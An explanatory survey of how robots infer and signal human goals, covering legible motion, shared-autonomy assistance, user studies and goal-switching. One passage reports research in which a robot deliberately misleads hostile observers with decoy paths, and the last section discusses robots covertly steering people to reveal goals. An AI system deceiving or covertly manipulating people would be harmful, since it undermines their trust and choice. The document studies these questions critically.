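Diners at one table may see a restaurant robot as it leaves the kitchen, while diners at another see it only as it turns the last corner. An exaggerated turn by the kitchen door doesn't help the second group work out where the robot is going. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, calculate a separate legibility score for each observer, using only the part of the path that observer can see. The viewing angle also matters. In the paper's worked example, someone sitting far to the left would see a hand's sideways movement as coming straight towards them, which makes it harder to judge.

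A robot may want to hide its goal from some observers. Yammanuru and colleagues give each observer a motive between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). The robot tries to maximise the sum of its legibility to friendly observers and its illegibility (1 minus legibility) to hostile ones, each multiplied by the strength of the observer's motive. If a friendly observer with a motive of 1 and a hostile one with a motive of −1 see the same stretch of the path, every path scores 1, so the robot can't gain by changing its path. It has to use places that only one of them can see. It may avoid the hostile observer's view, or head for a decoy while in it. Yammanuru and colleagues report that misleading the observer while in view sometimes works better than hiding.

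*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) uses Markov decision processes, in which the robot's actions may fail. The robot knows what the observer can see and uses this to track the observer's belief. At every step, it incurs a penalty that grows with how far that belief is from certainty about the true goal. A robot with a choice of two corridors might therefore take the one with a window. The method also allows for goals that change on the way, for instance because a customer cancels an order. It can also make the robot's next action predictable, by penalising each step in proportion to the probability that the observer's best guess about that action is wrong.

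### Adjusting legibility with diffusion models

Most methods for legible motion produce only the most legible path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the user choose how legible a movement should be. The method uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps.

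They first generated a wide variety of curved paths to each target, ranked them by legibility and labelled them from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). One network learned to produce a path for a given label, and a second learned to turn that path into robot commands.

In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach one of two blocks, the system succeeded every time. One measure gives higher scores to movements that stay away from the wrong block, especially early on. For the red block, the system scored 3.88 on this measure at its most legible setting, compared with 3.85 for an earlier diffusion method designed for legibility and 3.05 for one that was not.

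No people watched these movements. The score that Shi and colleagues used to label the paths depends only on the hand's position, so a hand at a given point gets the same probability whether it is approaching a block or moving away from it. The top label also refers only to the path in the training data that is most legible by that score. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, exaggeration stopped helping well before the extreme. A developer would therefore have to run tests with people to find the setting they understand best.

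### Lights, speech, gaze and projected paths

A robot can reveal its goal by speaking or gesturing instead of bending its path. Dragan and colleagues left open when a robot should use each method, so the comparison here is based mostly on what each signal can express.

A robot can name its goal aloud before moving its arm. If saying "blue cup" takes one second and the hand in the worked example moves at one unit per second, the person knows the goal after one second, sooner than with the sideways movement, and the robot can still take the direct path. But speech interrupts conversations, is hard to hear in a noisy workshop and would probably become tiring if the robot announced every cup. A vague phrase such as "the cup at the back" also doesn't identify the goal if there are two cups there. Dragan and Srinivasa have applied the same mathematics to pointing gestures, and they mention other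 researchers who used it to word a robot's requests clearly.

A light can silently show that the robot is about to move, but people have to learn what each colour means, and one lamp can't easily distinguish many goals. A path projected on the floor shows where the robot will drive, which helps people keep out of its way. The path may not reveal the goal if routes to several destinations share that stretch of floor, and boxes or people can cover it. It can also mislead people if the robot changes route before the projection is updated. A headset can show the same path in mid-air, though it may block part of the wearer's view. Designers of driverless vehicles face similar choices when they add outside displays for pedestrians.

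People may also miss or misunderstand any of these signals. Yammanuru and colleagues describe a method by Dadvar and colleagues that accounts for this by treating people as noisy sensors and choosing a combination of movement and explicit messages.

Combining signals helps only if they agree. Suppose a robot with a head usually looks at its target, so people assume it is four times as likely to look at its target as at the other object. After the hand has moved two units straight towards the left target, a glance to the left raises the probability people assign to that target from 86% to 96%. If the robot instead turns its cameras to the right to check for an obstacle, the probability drops to 61%. A designer could avoid this by putting the cameras where people don't mistake them for eyes.

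## How can a robot help before it is sure of the goal?

A robot can help with an unknown goal if some of its actions are useful for every goal the person might have. Suppose someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two cups at the far side of a table. The arm can start moving across the table before the robot has identified which cup the person wants. This is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person's commands and a machine's assistance together determine what a robot does.

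Many systems wait until they can predict a single goal and then assist with that one, an approach called predict-then-act. This works well when there are few goals and they are easy to tell apart. On a crowded table, though, the goal may become clear only when the person's hand has almost reached the object and they no longer need much help.

### Blending two commands

A robot that has predicted a goal doesn't have to take over completely. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, show that many earlier forms of assistance amount to a blend of two commands:

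$$\text{executed command} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

*U* is the user's command, *P* is what the robot would do to reach the predicted goal, and α is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose the user commands the hand to move forward at 10 centimetres per second, while the robot would move it left at the same speed. If α is 0.3, the hand moves forward at 7 centimetres per second and left at 3. If α is 0.7, it moves forward at 3 and left at 7.

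Dragan and Srinivasa propose that the robot's share should depend on how confident it is in its prediction. In their experiment, confidence was 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the predicted goal and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With *D* set to 1 metre, a hand 40 centimetres from the nearest cup gives a confidence of 0.6. The formula ignores the other cup, so if both cups are about 40 centimetres away, the robot is still about 60% confident in whichever is slightly nearer.

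In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall base the robot's help on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. The robot doesn't help until the gap exceeds 30 percentage points, and its share of control reaches a maximum of 70% when the gap exceeds 90 points. If the only possible goals are two cups, help starts when one cup's probability passes 65% and reaches its maximum when that probability passes 95%. Jain and Argall made the robot hold back because help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help.

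Blending can also produce a bad movement from two good ones. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot would steer right around it, an equal blend goes straight into the vase. The robot calculates its own command and the user's separately, so nothing in the method checks the resulting movement.

### Averaging over the possible goals

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) dropped the requirement that the robot settle on one goal before helping. Like Fern and colleagues, they treat only the person's goal as hidden and let the robot act on the probabilities it assigns to all the possible goals.

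After each joystick command, the robot updates the probability of every goal. For each goal *g*, it then works out *Q*, the cost of taking an action *a* now and continuing as well as possible afterwards. It averages these costs, weighted by its belief *b*, and looks for the action with the lowest average:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(a)$$

The table gives invented remaining costs for three moves towards the two cups and their averages at three levels of belief. Each move costs the same, so only the remaining costs matter.

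| Move | Remaining cost, left cup | Remaining cost, right cup | Average if left cup has 50% | Average if left cup has 60% | Average if left cup has 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Left | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Right | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

When the two cups are equally likely, the robot moves forward, although this isn't the best move for either cup. If the left cup has probability *p*, moving left has an average cost of 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*), which is lower than the cost of 4 for moving forward when *p* exceeds two thirds. Under Jain and Argall's rule, the robot would not help until one cup's probability passed 65%.

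The two-thirds threshold follows from the costs. If a wrong turn to the left raised the remaining cost to 10 instead of 6, the robot would keep moving forward until the left cup had a probability of 86%. In a blending system, the developer has to choose such thresholds.

Sometimes no move helps with both goals. If the hand is midway between the cups, any movement towards one takes it away from the other. The robot then leaves the movement to the user while it considers both cups equally likely, and helps more as one becomes more likely. When the hand is in this position, the method behaves much like blending.

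An exact solution would also have to consider everything the robot might learn from the user's future commands, which is infeasible for an arm that can move continuously in any direction. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards. They also calculate the remaining costs as if the user were about to let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish alone. With a simple cost function based on distance, the robot can repeat the calculation 50 times a second.

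The approximation gives no value to actions that would reveal the goal. Suppose the robot could also move the hand to a spot from which the user must push left for one cup and right for the other. The remaining cost from there is 4.5 for either cup, so the robot chooses to go forward at a cost of 4. But the cost is 4 only if the robot knows the goal after moving forward. If it still has to guess, and a wrong guess adds 3, the expected cost of going forward is 4 + 0.5 × 3, or 5.5, so the revealing move would have been better.

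Javdani and colleagues accept that their robot does not deliberately gather information about the person's goal, because a person steering an arm keeps giving commands that provide information anyway. They also expect that people would be frustrated by a robot that treated them as a source of answers. Deliberate information gathering is more useful when the person's ordinary actions reveal little about their goal.

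### Help that was faster but not always preferred

Javdani and colleagues compared the new method with blending by asking ten people with robotics experience to steer a robot arm with two joysticks. Each person grasped a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. They finished significantly faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less.

Participants also recognised that they were faster with the new method, but they felt less in control. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), their average answer was 2.9, but with only ten people, this preference wasn't statistically significant.

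*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* reports a larger experiment with a different result. In it, 23 able-bodied people used a robot arm made for people with disabilities to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two directions of movement or rotation at once, so users had to press a button to switch between three modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering without help, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

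People were faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending or no help, and they picked up the intended bite more often. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch modes with it. People ranked it above blending, even though they felt less in control. Full autonomy was faster still, but it took away the choice of food, and one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked steering without help above both full autonomy and blending, though not significantly.

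The order of the steps probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. When grasping objects, people could easily steer the hand most of the way, and the blending system then helped to turn it. With the fork, they had to do the tedious part first, switching modes and pointing the fork downwards before lining it up with a bite. On average, blending gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds, while people using hindsight optimisation finished in 18.5 seconds.

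A better predict-then-act system might have started helping sooner. The blending system in both experiments based its confidence on the distance to the nearest target. When Jain and Argall compared four ways of inferring the goal with 12 novices, this measure would have triggered help significantly later than the other three. The fork experiment is therefore clearer evidence against waiting for that measure than against predicting a goal at all.

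The participants also weren't the people who most need such an arm. Dragan and Srinivasa cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues that included people with spinal cord injuries. Users in that study preferred manual control to autonomous grasping, but the autonomous mode was not clearly faster. In an experiment by You and Hauser, autonomy saved a lot of time on a difficult simulated task, and people preferred it.

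### Working on different parts of a task

A robot with its own arms can use the same calculation to stay out of a person's way. In the same paper's gift-wrapping experiment, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot HERB stamped them. The person and HERB couldn't easily work on the same box at once. If the person seemed to be reaching for either of two boxes, HERB could start moving towards the others before knowing which of the two the person wanted.

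The researchers compared hindsight optimisation with two other methods in a study of 28 people, two of whom they excluded. With the fixed method, HERB stamped the boxes in a random order whatever the person did. With predict-then-act, HERB waited until it was 50% confident of the person's goal, chose a different box and then ignored any change in the person's movements. The researchers counted a collision whenever the person's hand and HERB's came within 8 centimetres of each other.

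| Method | HERB's working time | Total time | People with a collision | Rating without a collision (out of 7) | Rating with a collision (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 46.4 seconds | 58.6 seconds | 12 of 26 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Predict-then-act | 56.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 8 of 26 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Hindsight optimisation | 64.6 seconds | 65.9 seconds | 0 of 26 | 5.3 | none |

Hindsight optimisation prevented collisions but made the whole task slower. People waited an average of 0.5 seconds for HERB, compared with 1.6 seconds for the fixed order. But they usually finished before HERB did, so HERB's slower movements determined the total time. Part of the delay may come from the software that planned the arm's path, because the other two methods used a planner that produced more efficient movements.

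People's ratings depended on whether they had had a collision, and the method made no further significant difference. The fixed order was the fastest method, but nearly half of the people who worked with it had a collision.

In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested whether a robot that infers goals makes a team faster. They analysed data from 196 online participants, who each controlled a figure on a screen and worked with three virtual robots. The person and the robot had to visit five or six places as quickly as possible. Either could visit some of the places alone, but both had to be at the others at the same time.

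The first robot kept to its original plan unless the person's actions made it impossible. The second replanned each time the person reached a place, and the third replanned while the person was still moving. For half of the participants, the third robot received each participant's next goal as soon as they chose it. For the other half, it had to infer the goal from the figure's curved path.

The robot that replanned on arrival saved an average of 0.52 seconds per round compared with the fixed one. Compared with replanning on arrival, inferring the goal during the movement saved another 0.47 seconds, and knowing it exactly saved 0.69 seconds. People preferred the robots that anticipated their goals, and this preference grew as they gained experience.

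The inferring robot was useful even though it inferred the wrong goal about 27% of the time. Like predict-then-act systems, it acted on the single most likely goal, but it kept revising its choice, so a wrong guess might send it only a few steps in the wrong direction. In the gift-wrapping experiment, the predict-then-act robot carried on with its chosen box even if the person had changed course. A system that predicts one goal can limit the damage from mistakes by checking its prediction as it moves.

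The online task made anticipation easier than it would be beside a real robot. Participants clicked on a destination and their figure travelled there along a preset path, so they couldn't hesitate on the way or react to the robot. Liu and colleagues also note that anticipation may not help where a factory has already scheduled the work, because people there may prefer the robot to lead.

### When assistance works against the user

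A robot that is confident in the wrong goal can take a long time to correct. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students make a robot grasp one of two objects by moving their own arms, which a camera tracked. With "timid" help, the robot's share of control increased with its confidence but never reached 100%. With "aggressive" help, the robot took charge once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers either told the robot the right goal or made it assume that the goal was the nearer object, which was wrong.

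Every student was faster with aggressive help when the object was hard to reach and the robot was right, but timid help was much better when the robot was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This implies that aggressive help loses about five times as much time when it is wrong as it saves when it is right. The exact ratio comes from eight people and from errors the researchers arranged, so it may not apply to other robots.

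People who notice a mistake often fight the assistance. If the robot has a share of 0.7 in the blend and moves towards the wrong cup, a user who pushes equally hard in the opposite direction contributes only 0.3, so the hand continues towards the wrong cup at 40% of full speed. The user can reverse it only if they push harder or the robot's share falls below one half. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the user can always find some command that gets the hand moving again, unless the robot responds to every command by exactly cancelling it. The proof doesn't cover how long this will take or how annoying it will be.

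The evidence a robot uses determines whether pushing back changes its belief. In the legibility example, moving the hand two units straight towards the left target raised that target's probability from 50% to 86%. If the robot had carried the hand there, a system that looked only at the hand's position would become 86% confident without any evidence from the user, and would then help more strongly in the same direction. Javdani and colleagues prevent this by updating the belief only from the user's commands.

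Even a robot that has identified the right goal can get in the person's way if it misjudges where that goal is. In the fork experiment, small errors in the camera's measurements sometimes put the robot's target slightly to one side of the food. When people tried to correct the fork, the robot kept moving it back. The researchers suggest that a robot should detect this kind of disagreement and reduce its help.

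Some users adapt to the assistance, which makes their commands less informative. In the grasping experiment, some of those who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the task and used the joystick only to correct it. One person never used the joystick for one direction of movement because the robot always moved that way by itself. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, people moved less precisely when the robot helped aggressively, which made their goals harder to predict.

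Suppose a user has learned that the arm crosses the table by itself, and lets go of the joystick 80% of the time whichever cup they want. Letting go is then equally likely for both goals, so it doesn't change the robot's belief about which cup the user wants. This does no harm while both cups require the same movement. But when the paths separate, the robot has learned nothing from the first part of the movement, and the user has to notice in time that it needs a command.

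Javdani and colleagues' method, hindsight optimisation, assumes that users act as if the robot were not helping, so it doesn't account for users adapting to the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues instead estimate how likely each user is to change goals in response to the robot. Their calculation becomes infeasible when the arm can move continuously, which is the case hindsight optimisation was designed for.

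### Remedies tested in 2025 and 2026

The simplest remedy is to give the user more control when the robot is unsure of the goal. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained a system to do this at points where the robot could sensibly go in more than one direction, for example towards either of two goals. Such a point is a critical decision point if the goals call for different movements, because the user's next command shows which goal they want.

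BRACE, a system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), also varies how much it helps. In the user studies, its assistance level averaged about 0.28 while the user's intent was ambiguous and rose to about 0.74 as the system became more confident. Twelve people tried it while steering a cursor on a screen. They gave positive feedback, but this may be partly because the screen showed which goal BRACE had inferred and how much it was helping.

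The amount of help people want also depends on how difficult each part of the task is. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a system for steering a robot past obstacles, which gives little help in open space and more when the robot is about to hit something or reach the predicted goal. All participants considered this amount suitable, while they called a competing method "too present" and "too aggressive". This is consistent with the fork experiment, in which people valued early help most, because turning a fork with a two-way joystick is harder without help than crossing an open floor.

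A robot can also show the user which goal it has inferred, so that they can correct it before it has gone far. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot arm moves in a way that makes the inferred goal clear when it is confident, and gives the user more control when it isn't. In simulation and with a real arm, people understood better which goal the robot had inferred and put less effort into steering than with ordinary shared autonomy. Clearer movement may especially help people who have stopped steering, because it shows them when to start again.

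When the robot considers both cups equally likely, moving straight ahead is the most useful move but also the least revealing. Bending the path towards one cup to make the movement more legible would suggest a decision that the robot hasn't made. A separate display could instead show that both cups are still possible. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tested brief and detailed displays of the inferred goal, both visual and audible, with 25 people. The robot's control method stayed the same throughout, so differences between the displays wouldn't come from the robot helping better with one of them.

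*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) adds communicative guidance from the robot to a blending system. The experiment compares this with ordinary blending and with no assistance, and includes cases where the user switches objects partway through. Those cases matter because help that was correct a moment earlier can then work against the user.

Better inference can prevent some of these conflicts. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter, which represents the robot's belief as a set of weighted guesses and updates them as evidence arrives. Eleven of 12 users preferred this system to two other assistance systems and to steering without help. They said that one of the other systems often resisted their commands, and that the other kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal.

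*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) reports that without Bayesian filtering, its system often switched to the wrong goal, especially at the start of a task. The researchers believe people are less likely to fight the assistance when the system's estimate of their goal is steadier. The full system had a higher success rate than manual control and all the other assistance methods, but people still rated manual control higher on several questions. This may be because the robot didn't adapt its movements to how each person liked to work.

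Javdani and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a robot should learn the costs that matter to each user. Someone who used a robot arm every day would provide far more data for this than the six recorded grasps each participant made in their experiment.

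## What can a robot do when the goal is unclear, changes or is not on its list?

A robot that averages over the possible goals can help before it has identified the right one, but it doesn't try to find out which it is. It could ask the person, or choose its own actions so that the person's next action reveals the goal.

### Leading a person to a revealing choice

Ghose and colleagues call a situation a critical decision point if people with different goals would do different things next. To find such situations, they compare the actions they expect under every pair of goals and add up the differences:

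$$M(s,H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s,H),\; \pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s,H)\big)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *H* is the history of actions so far, and π gives the probability of each possible next action for a person with a particular goal. *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A situation counts as a critical decision point if *M* exceeds a threshold the designer sets.

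Suppose a person is making either oatmeal or a parfait. Both dishes need a spoon, but only oatmeal needs salt and only the parfait needs sugar. For either dish, the person would fetch the spoon next with a probability of 0.6, and otherwise the salt or sugar that the dish needs. If *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two dishes' probabilities for each next action, it is 0.4. If the robot fetches the spoon, the person has only the salt or the sugar left to fetch, and *D* rises to its maximum of 1. In Ghose and colleagues' version of the example, the person then fetches the sugar, so the robot gets a glass for the parfait.

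To find such moves, the robot simulates sequences of four moves, alternating between its own actions and the person's likely replies. It follows only the five most likely actions at each point, which gives at most 625 possible futures. It scores each future by how many goals the actions would suit and by how much the person's replies would change its estimate of their goal. It then takes the first action of the best future, watches what the person does and plans again. A neural network trained on 300,000 sequences of cooking steps estimates the goal probabilities, because the steps in the recipes can be done in too many orders to check one by one.

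The steering works because, under the task's rules, the person and the robot take turns, neither may wait, and no action can happen twice. When the robot completes a step shared by several goals, the person can no longer take it, so eventually only steps that reveal the person's goal remain. A real cook could instead do something that doesn't reveal the goal, such as wiping the counter.

### How well the method worked

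In simulation, a robot and a simulated cook prepared 30 recipes, which would have taken an average of 18.7 steps each without mistakes. Ghose and colleagues compared their method with two existing ones and with a version of critical decision points that ignores history. They also prepared two of the recipes with a real robot arm. The table shows how many extra steps each method caused.

| Method | Simulation, average | Real robot, smoothie | Real robot, parfait |
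|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain maximisation | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

Bayesian delegation infers which task each partner is probably doing and acts on the most likely answer. When recipes overlap, several remain plausible, so the most likely one is often wrong. In the smoothie trial, the robot poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender, and mistakes like this made its later guesses worse.

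Information gain maximisation selects actions that would make the robot's belief more certain, even if the belief is settling on the wrong goal. It therefore committed to specific ingredients too early, such as an onion for the smoothie. The version without history treated each situation separately and combined actions that don't occur together in any recipe, such as fetching both a glass and a mixing spoon.

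The full method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. Ghose and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method's score separately. A robot that chose actions only for suiting many goals predicted the goal well but took many unnecessary steps. A robot that chose actions only to change its belief about the goal took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted the goal poorly. One might expect the opposite, and the result suggests that completing the shared steps does much to reveal the goal.

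The advantage may not be the same size on other tasks. Ghose and colleagues had to adapt both existing methods, because Bayesian delegation was designed for partners who act at the same time and information gain maximisation was designed for driverless cars. Their version of Bayesian delegation also looked only two moves ahead instead of four. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds.

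In two case studies with the real robot, one of the researchers played the cook. The ingredients were artificial, and the researcher described each action aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise it by camera. These trials show that the system can run on a real robot arm, but someone who knows how the robot works may behave differently from an ordinary cook.

### When the person changes their mind

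A robot that is highly confident about a person's goal can be slow to detect that the person has abandoned it. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) address this in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*. Before every update, their robot assumes a 99% chance that the person still has the same intention and divides the remaining 1% among the alternatives.

Suppose there are two goals, and the robot gives the new one a probability of one in a million. Each observation is four times as likely under the new goal as under the old one. With ordinary Bayesian updates, the new goal becomes the more likely one after ten observations. If the robot allows for a change of goal at each observation, it takes only four.

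The right allowance for change depends on the task. Huang and colleagues' robot updates its belief 30 times a second, so a 1% chance of change per update means an intention lasts about 3.3 seconds on average. That is reasonable for a hand moving between parts but too short for someone cooking dinner. A large allowance also makes the belief fluctuate, so the robot decides that a person is aligning a part only if the probability stays above 80% for two seconds.

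Ten people tested the system by assembling electrical connectors. They aligned the parts and a robot arm pushed them together. When a push failed, the person could take hold of the arm and guide it to the right place, so the robot had to distinguish reaching for a part from reaching for the arm. It sometimes got this wrong when a hand only passed nearby, and moved towards the hand to offer help.

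One version of the system kept checking its inference as the arm approached and turned back if the hand was heading elsewhere. In trials with at least one wrong inference, people pushed with an average force of 1.0 newtons with the checks and 1.7 without them. They also rated the system's understanding of whether they wanted help at 4.7 out of 5 with the checks and 3.7 without them. The trials took 178 seconds with the checks and 202 without, a difference well within the margin of error.

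People finished in 64 seconds with a simpler robot that moved only when they guided it, compared with 167 seconds with the version of the intention-tracking robot that included checks. However, they used more than three times as much energy with the simpler robot.

In a longer task, the robot also has to work out which of the person's earlier actions still matter. *I've Changed My Mind* gives the example of a mason who stops laying bricks when it rains and goes indoors to put up drywall. The water the robot has already brought is still useful for rinsing tools, but there is no point in mixing more mortar.

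In the paper's method, the robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions. The actions in each subset could all serve a single goal. The robot adds each new action to every subset. If no subset then fits any stored recipe for reaching a goal, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It looks for new subsets by dropping past actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the remaining actions and the latest one fit a recipe together.

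In the only robot trial, a researcher began making a berry smoothie, then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. No smoothie recipe includes this step, but if the robot ignores that the blender is on, the berries and the yogurt in the glass fit a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change and fetched oats. With a recursive Bayesian method, which relies on a short history of actions, the robot had difficulty identifying the parfait until the last step.

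In simulations of all 870 possible switches between two recipes, the new method identified the second recipe sooner and caused fewer extra steps than the recursive Bayesian method. It did so even when the simulated cook had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. However, each cook changed recipes only once, and the robot had a list of all the recipes.

The method can't detect a change until the person does something that contradicts the old goal. The delay is harmless if the person has fetched only yogurt and berries, since both dishes need them. A mistake can also look like a change of goal. If the person had put the yogurt in the glass by accident, the robot would have started helping with a parfait the person didn't want.

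### Goals that are not on the list

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* presents BALI, a system in which a language model proposes candidate goals during the task. If someone says "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and fetches oats and fruit, the model might propose fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait. It scores each goal against what the person has said and done, and adds and removes goals as the person continues. The robot favours actions that suit several of the proposed goals and the stated preferences. Cutting up fruit suits both dishes, while adding chocolate chips would conflict with "healthy".

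BALI asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the cost of interrupting:

$$\frac{-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)}{\log n} > C(t)$$

The left side measures how evenly the belief is spread over the *n* candidate goals. It is 1 if all the goals are equally likely and 0 if the robot is certain. The cost *C* is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, so that the robot doesn't ask one question after another.

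Suppose one of four dishes has a probability of 70% and the others have 10% each, which makes the left side 0.68. Suppose also that the cost falls from 0.9 to 0.4 over the five steps after the robot asks a question. After two steps, the cost is 0.7 and the robot stays silent. After three steps, the cost is 0.6 and the robot asks again.

To choose a question, BALI calculates how uncertain it would be after each possible answer and takes the average. For simplicity, the researchers assume that all answers are equally likely, which can lead to a poor choice. Suppose the candidates are oatmeal, stew, parfait and salad, all equally likely. Asking "Warm or chilled?" always leaves two dishes. Asking whether the dish contains yogurt identifies the parfait one time in four but otherwise leaves three dishes. The temperature question is better on average, but a robot that treats "yes" and "no" as equally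 likely would ask about yogurt.

The researchers tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions, each beginning with two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". Recipes averaged 22.7 steps. The table shows the average number of mistakes the robot made per meal, with and without a list of the 30 recipes the cook might be making.

| What the robot used | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
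| A large language model alone | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| Dialogue alone | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Actions alone | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| BALI with questions | 3.1–4.1 | 1.6 |

Combining speech and actions helped most when the robot had no list of possible goals. The lower figure for BALI with questions comes from a larger language model, so the questions don't account for the whole improvement. The robot asked roughly two questions per meal, and its top guess was right 75% to 79% of the time, compared with 58% without questions. The researchers also report that its last wrong guess came within the first 7% of the task. This can't be true of the top guess if that was right only 75% to 79% of the time, so the 7% figure may refer to the top three guesses.

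Knowing the recipes well was still more useful than asking. When the robot had the list and many stored ways of preparing each dish, it made 0.12 mistakes per meal without asking questions and none when it asked an average of 1.2 questions. The test without the list was easier than an unfamiliar kitchen would be, because the simulated cook still made one of the 30 recipes and made no mistakes.

Three people from the research group who hadn't worked on the project tried the system with a real robot. One asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that could have gone into several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and correctly inferred from the answer that they were making a salad. Another asked for "something quick" and started on a smoothie, but the robot turned on the blender before all the ingredients were there.

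### Asking, watching or probing

Watching is the least intrusive option, but it can leave the person waiting. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of active goal recognition, in which the robot works out the goal partly through its actions, including when it looks and what it fetches. In the paper's scenario, a worker builds one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter with parts in different colours. Each type needs four parts common to both and two of its own. The robot usually brings the common parts first and holds back the others until it is confident about the type.

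In 20 simulated runs of one scenario, the worker always finished the hotel. The runs took an average of 344 seconds, and the worker spent 227 of them waiting for parts. Much of the delay came from slow planning and cautious driving, so a faster robot could shorten the wait with the same strategy. Watching the worker didn't help when all the type-specific parts were missing, because nothing the worker could do would show which type they were building. The robot then brought a part for one type and, if the worker didn't use it, a part for the other.

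A robot can probe for a worker's goal by bringing a part and seeing whether the worker uses it. This has little downside if the robot has nothing better to do and the worker can ignore the part. Fetching something that every goal needs has even less downside, because the trip is useful whatever the robot learns. But probing works only if the robot can predict how people with different goals would respond. It may infer the wrong goal when someone pauses or always fetches the sugar early.

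Asking a question can reveal things that the person's actions haven't shown, but it takes their attention, and the answer may be vague. In the simulations, asking seems to have helped more when the robot had no list of goals. When it had the list, a robot that relied on critical decision points and never heard the person's preferences made 2.1 mistakes per meal, compared with 1.6 for BALI with questions. The real BALI system took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step. If it needed that long on each of its own turns, it would add about two and a half minutes to an average recipe.

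The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a question takes five seconds of someone's time and fetching the wrong part wastes 30 seconds, asking is worthwhile when the robot would otherwise be wrong more than one time in six, assuming the answer makes the goal clear. Pouring an ingredient into the wrong container may ruin the meal, so the robot should ask even when it is much less likely to be wrong. If the person is about to reveal the goal anyway, waiting a few seconds is better than asking.

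### What the timing of a correction adds

People also reveal their goals when they stop a robot that is doing the wrong thing. A robot can learn from where they push it, and possibly from when. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a neural network to predict when someone with a given goal would step in, based on features of the robot's motion such as how directly it is heading for that goal, how legible the motion is and whether it has just changed direction. They then used Bayes' rule with these predictions to infer the person's goal from the timing of a correction.

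Suppose a person grabs a robot arm and starts pushing it in a direction that could lead to either of two holes, B or C. The arm has been moving away from B for several seconds but has only just turned away from C. Someone who wanted B would probably have corrected it earlier, so the chance of a correction at this moment might be 5% if the person wants B and 20% if they want C. If the two holes were equally likely before the push, the probability that the person wants C is now 80%. The robot can start moving towards C before the person has finished pushing.

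Wang and colleagues found that timing improved such early guesses about the goal. It added little once the person had let go of the arm and the robot was trying to learn exactly where an object should go, presumably because the point of release already provided most of that information.

When people step in also depends on how much they trust the robot. In the same group's earlier experiment with coloured shapes, people stepped in sooner when the robot was usually right. A robot that didn't account for this could mistake a change in trust for a different goal.

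### When probing becomes manipulation

A robot that arranges a situation to make someone reveal a goal is influencing them, usually without telling them. In its mildest form, this resembles ordinary teamwork, as when a colleague lays out the tools that two jobs share and sees which job you start. The robot does useful work, and the person can still choose any dish and doesn't have to answer questions. This may especially help people who have difficulty speaking, which is one of the reasons Ghose and colleagues give for inferring goals from actions.

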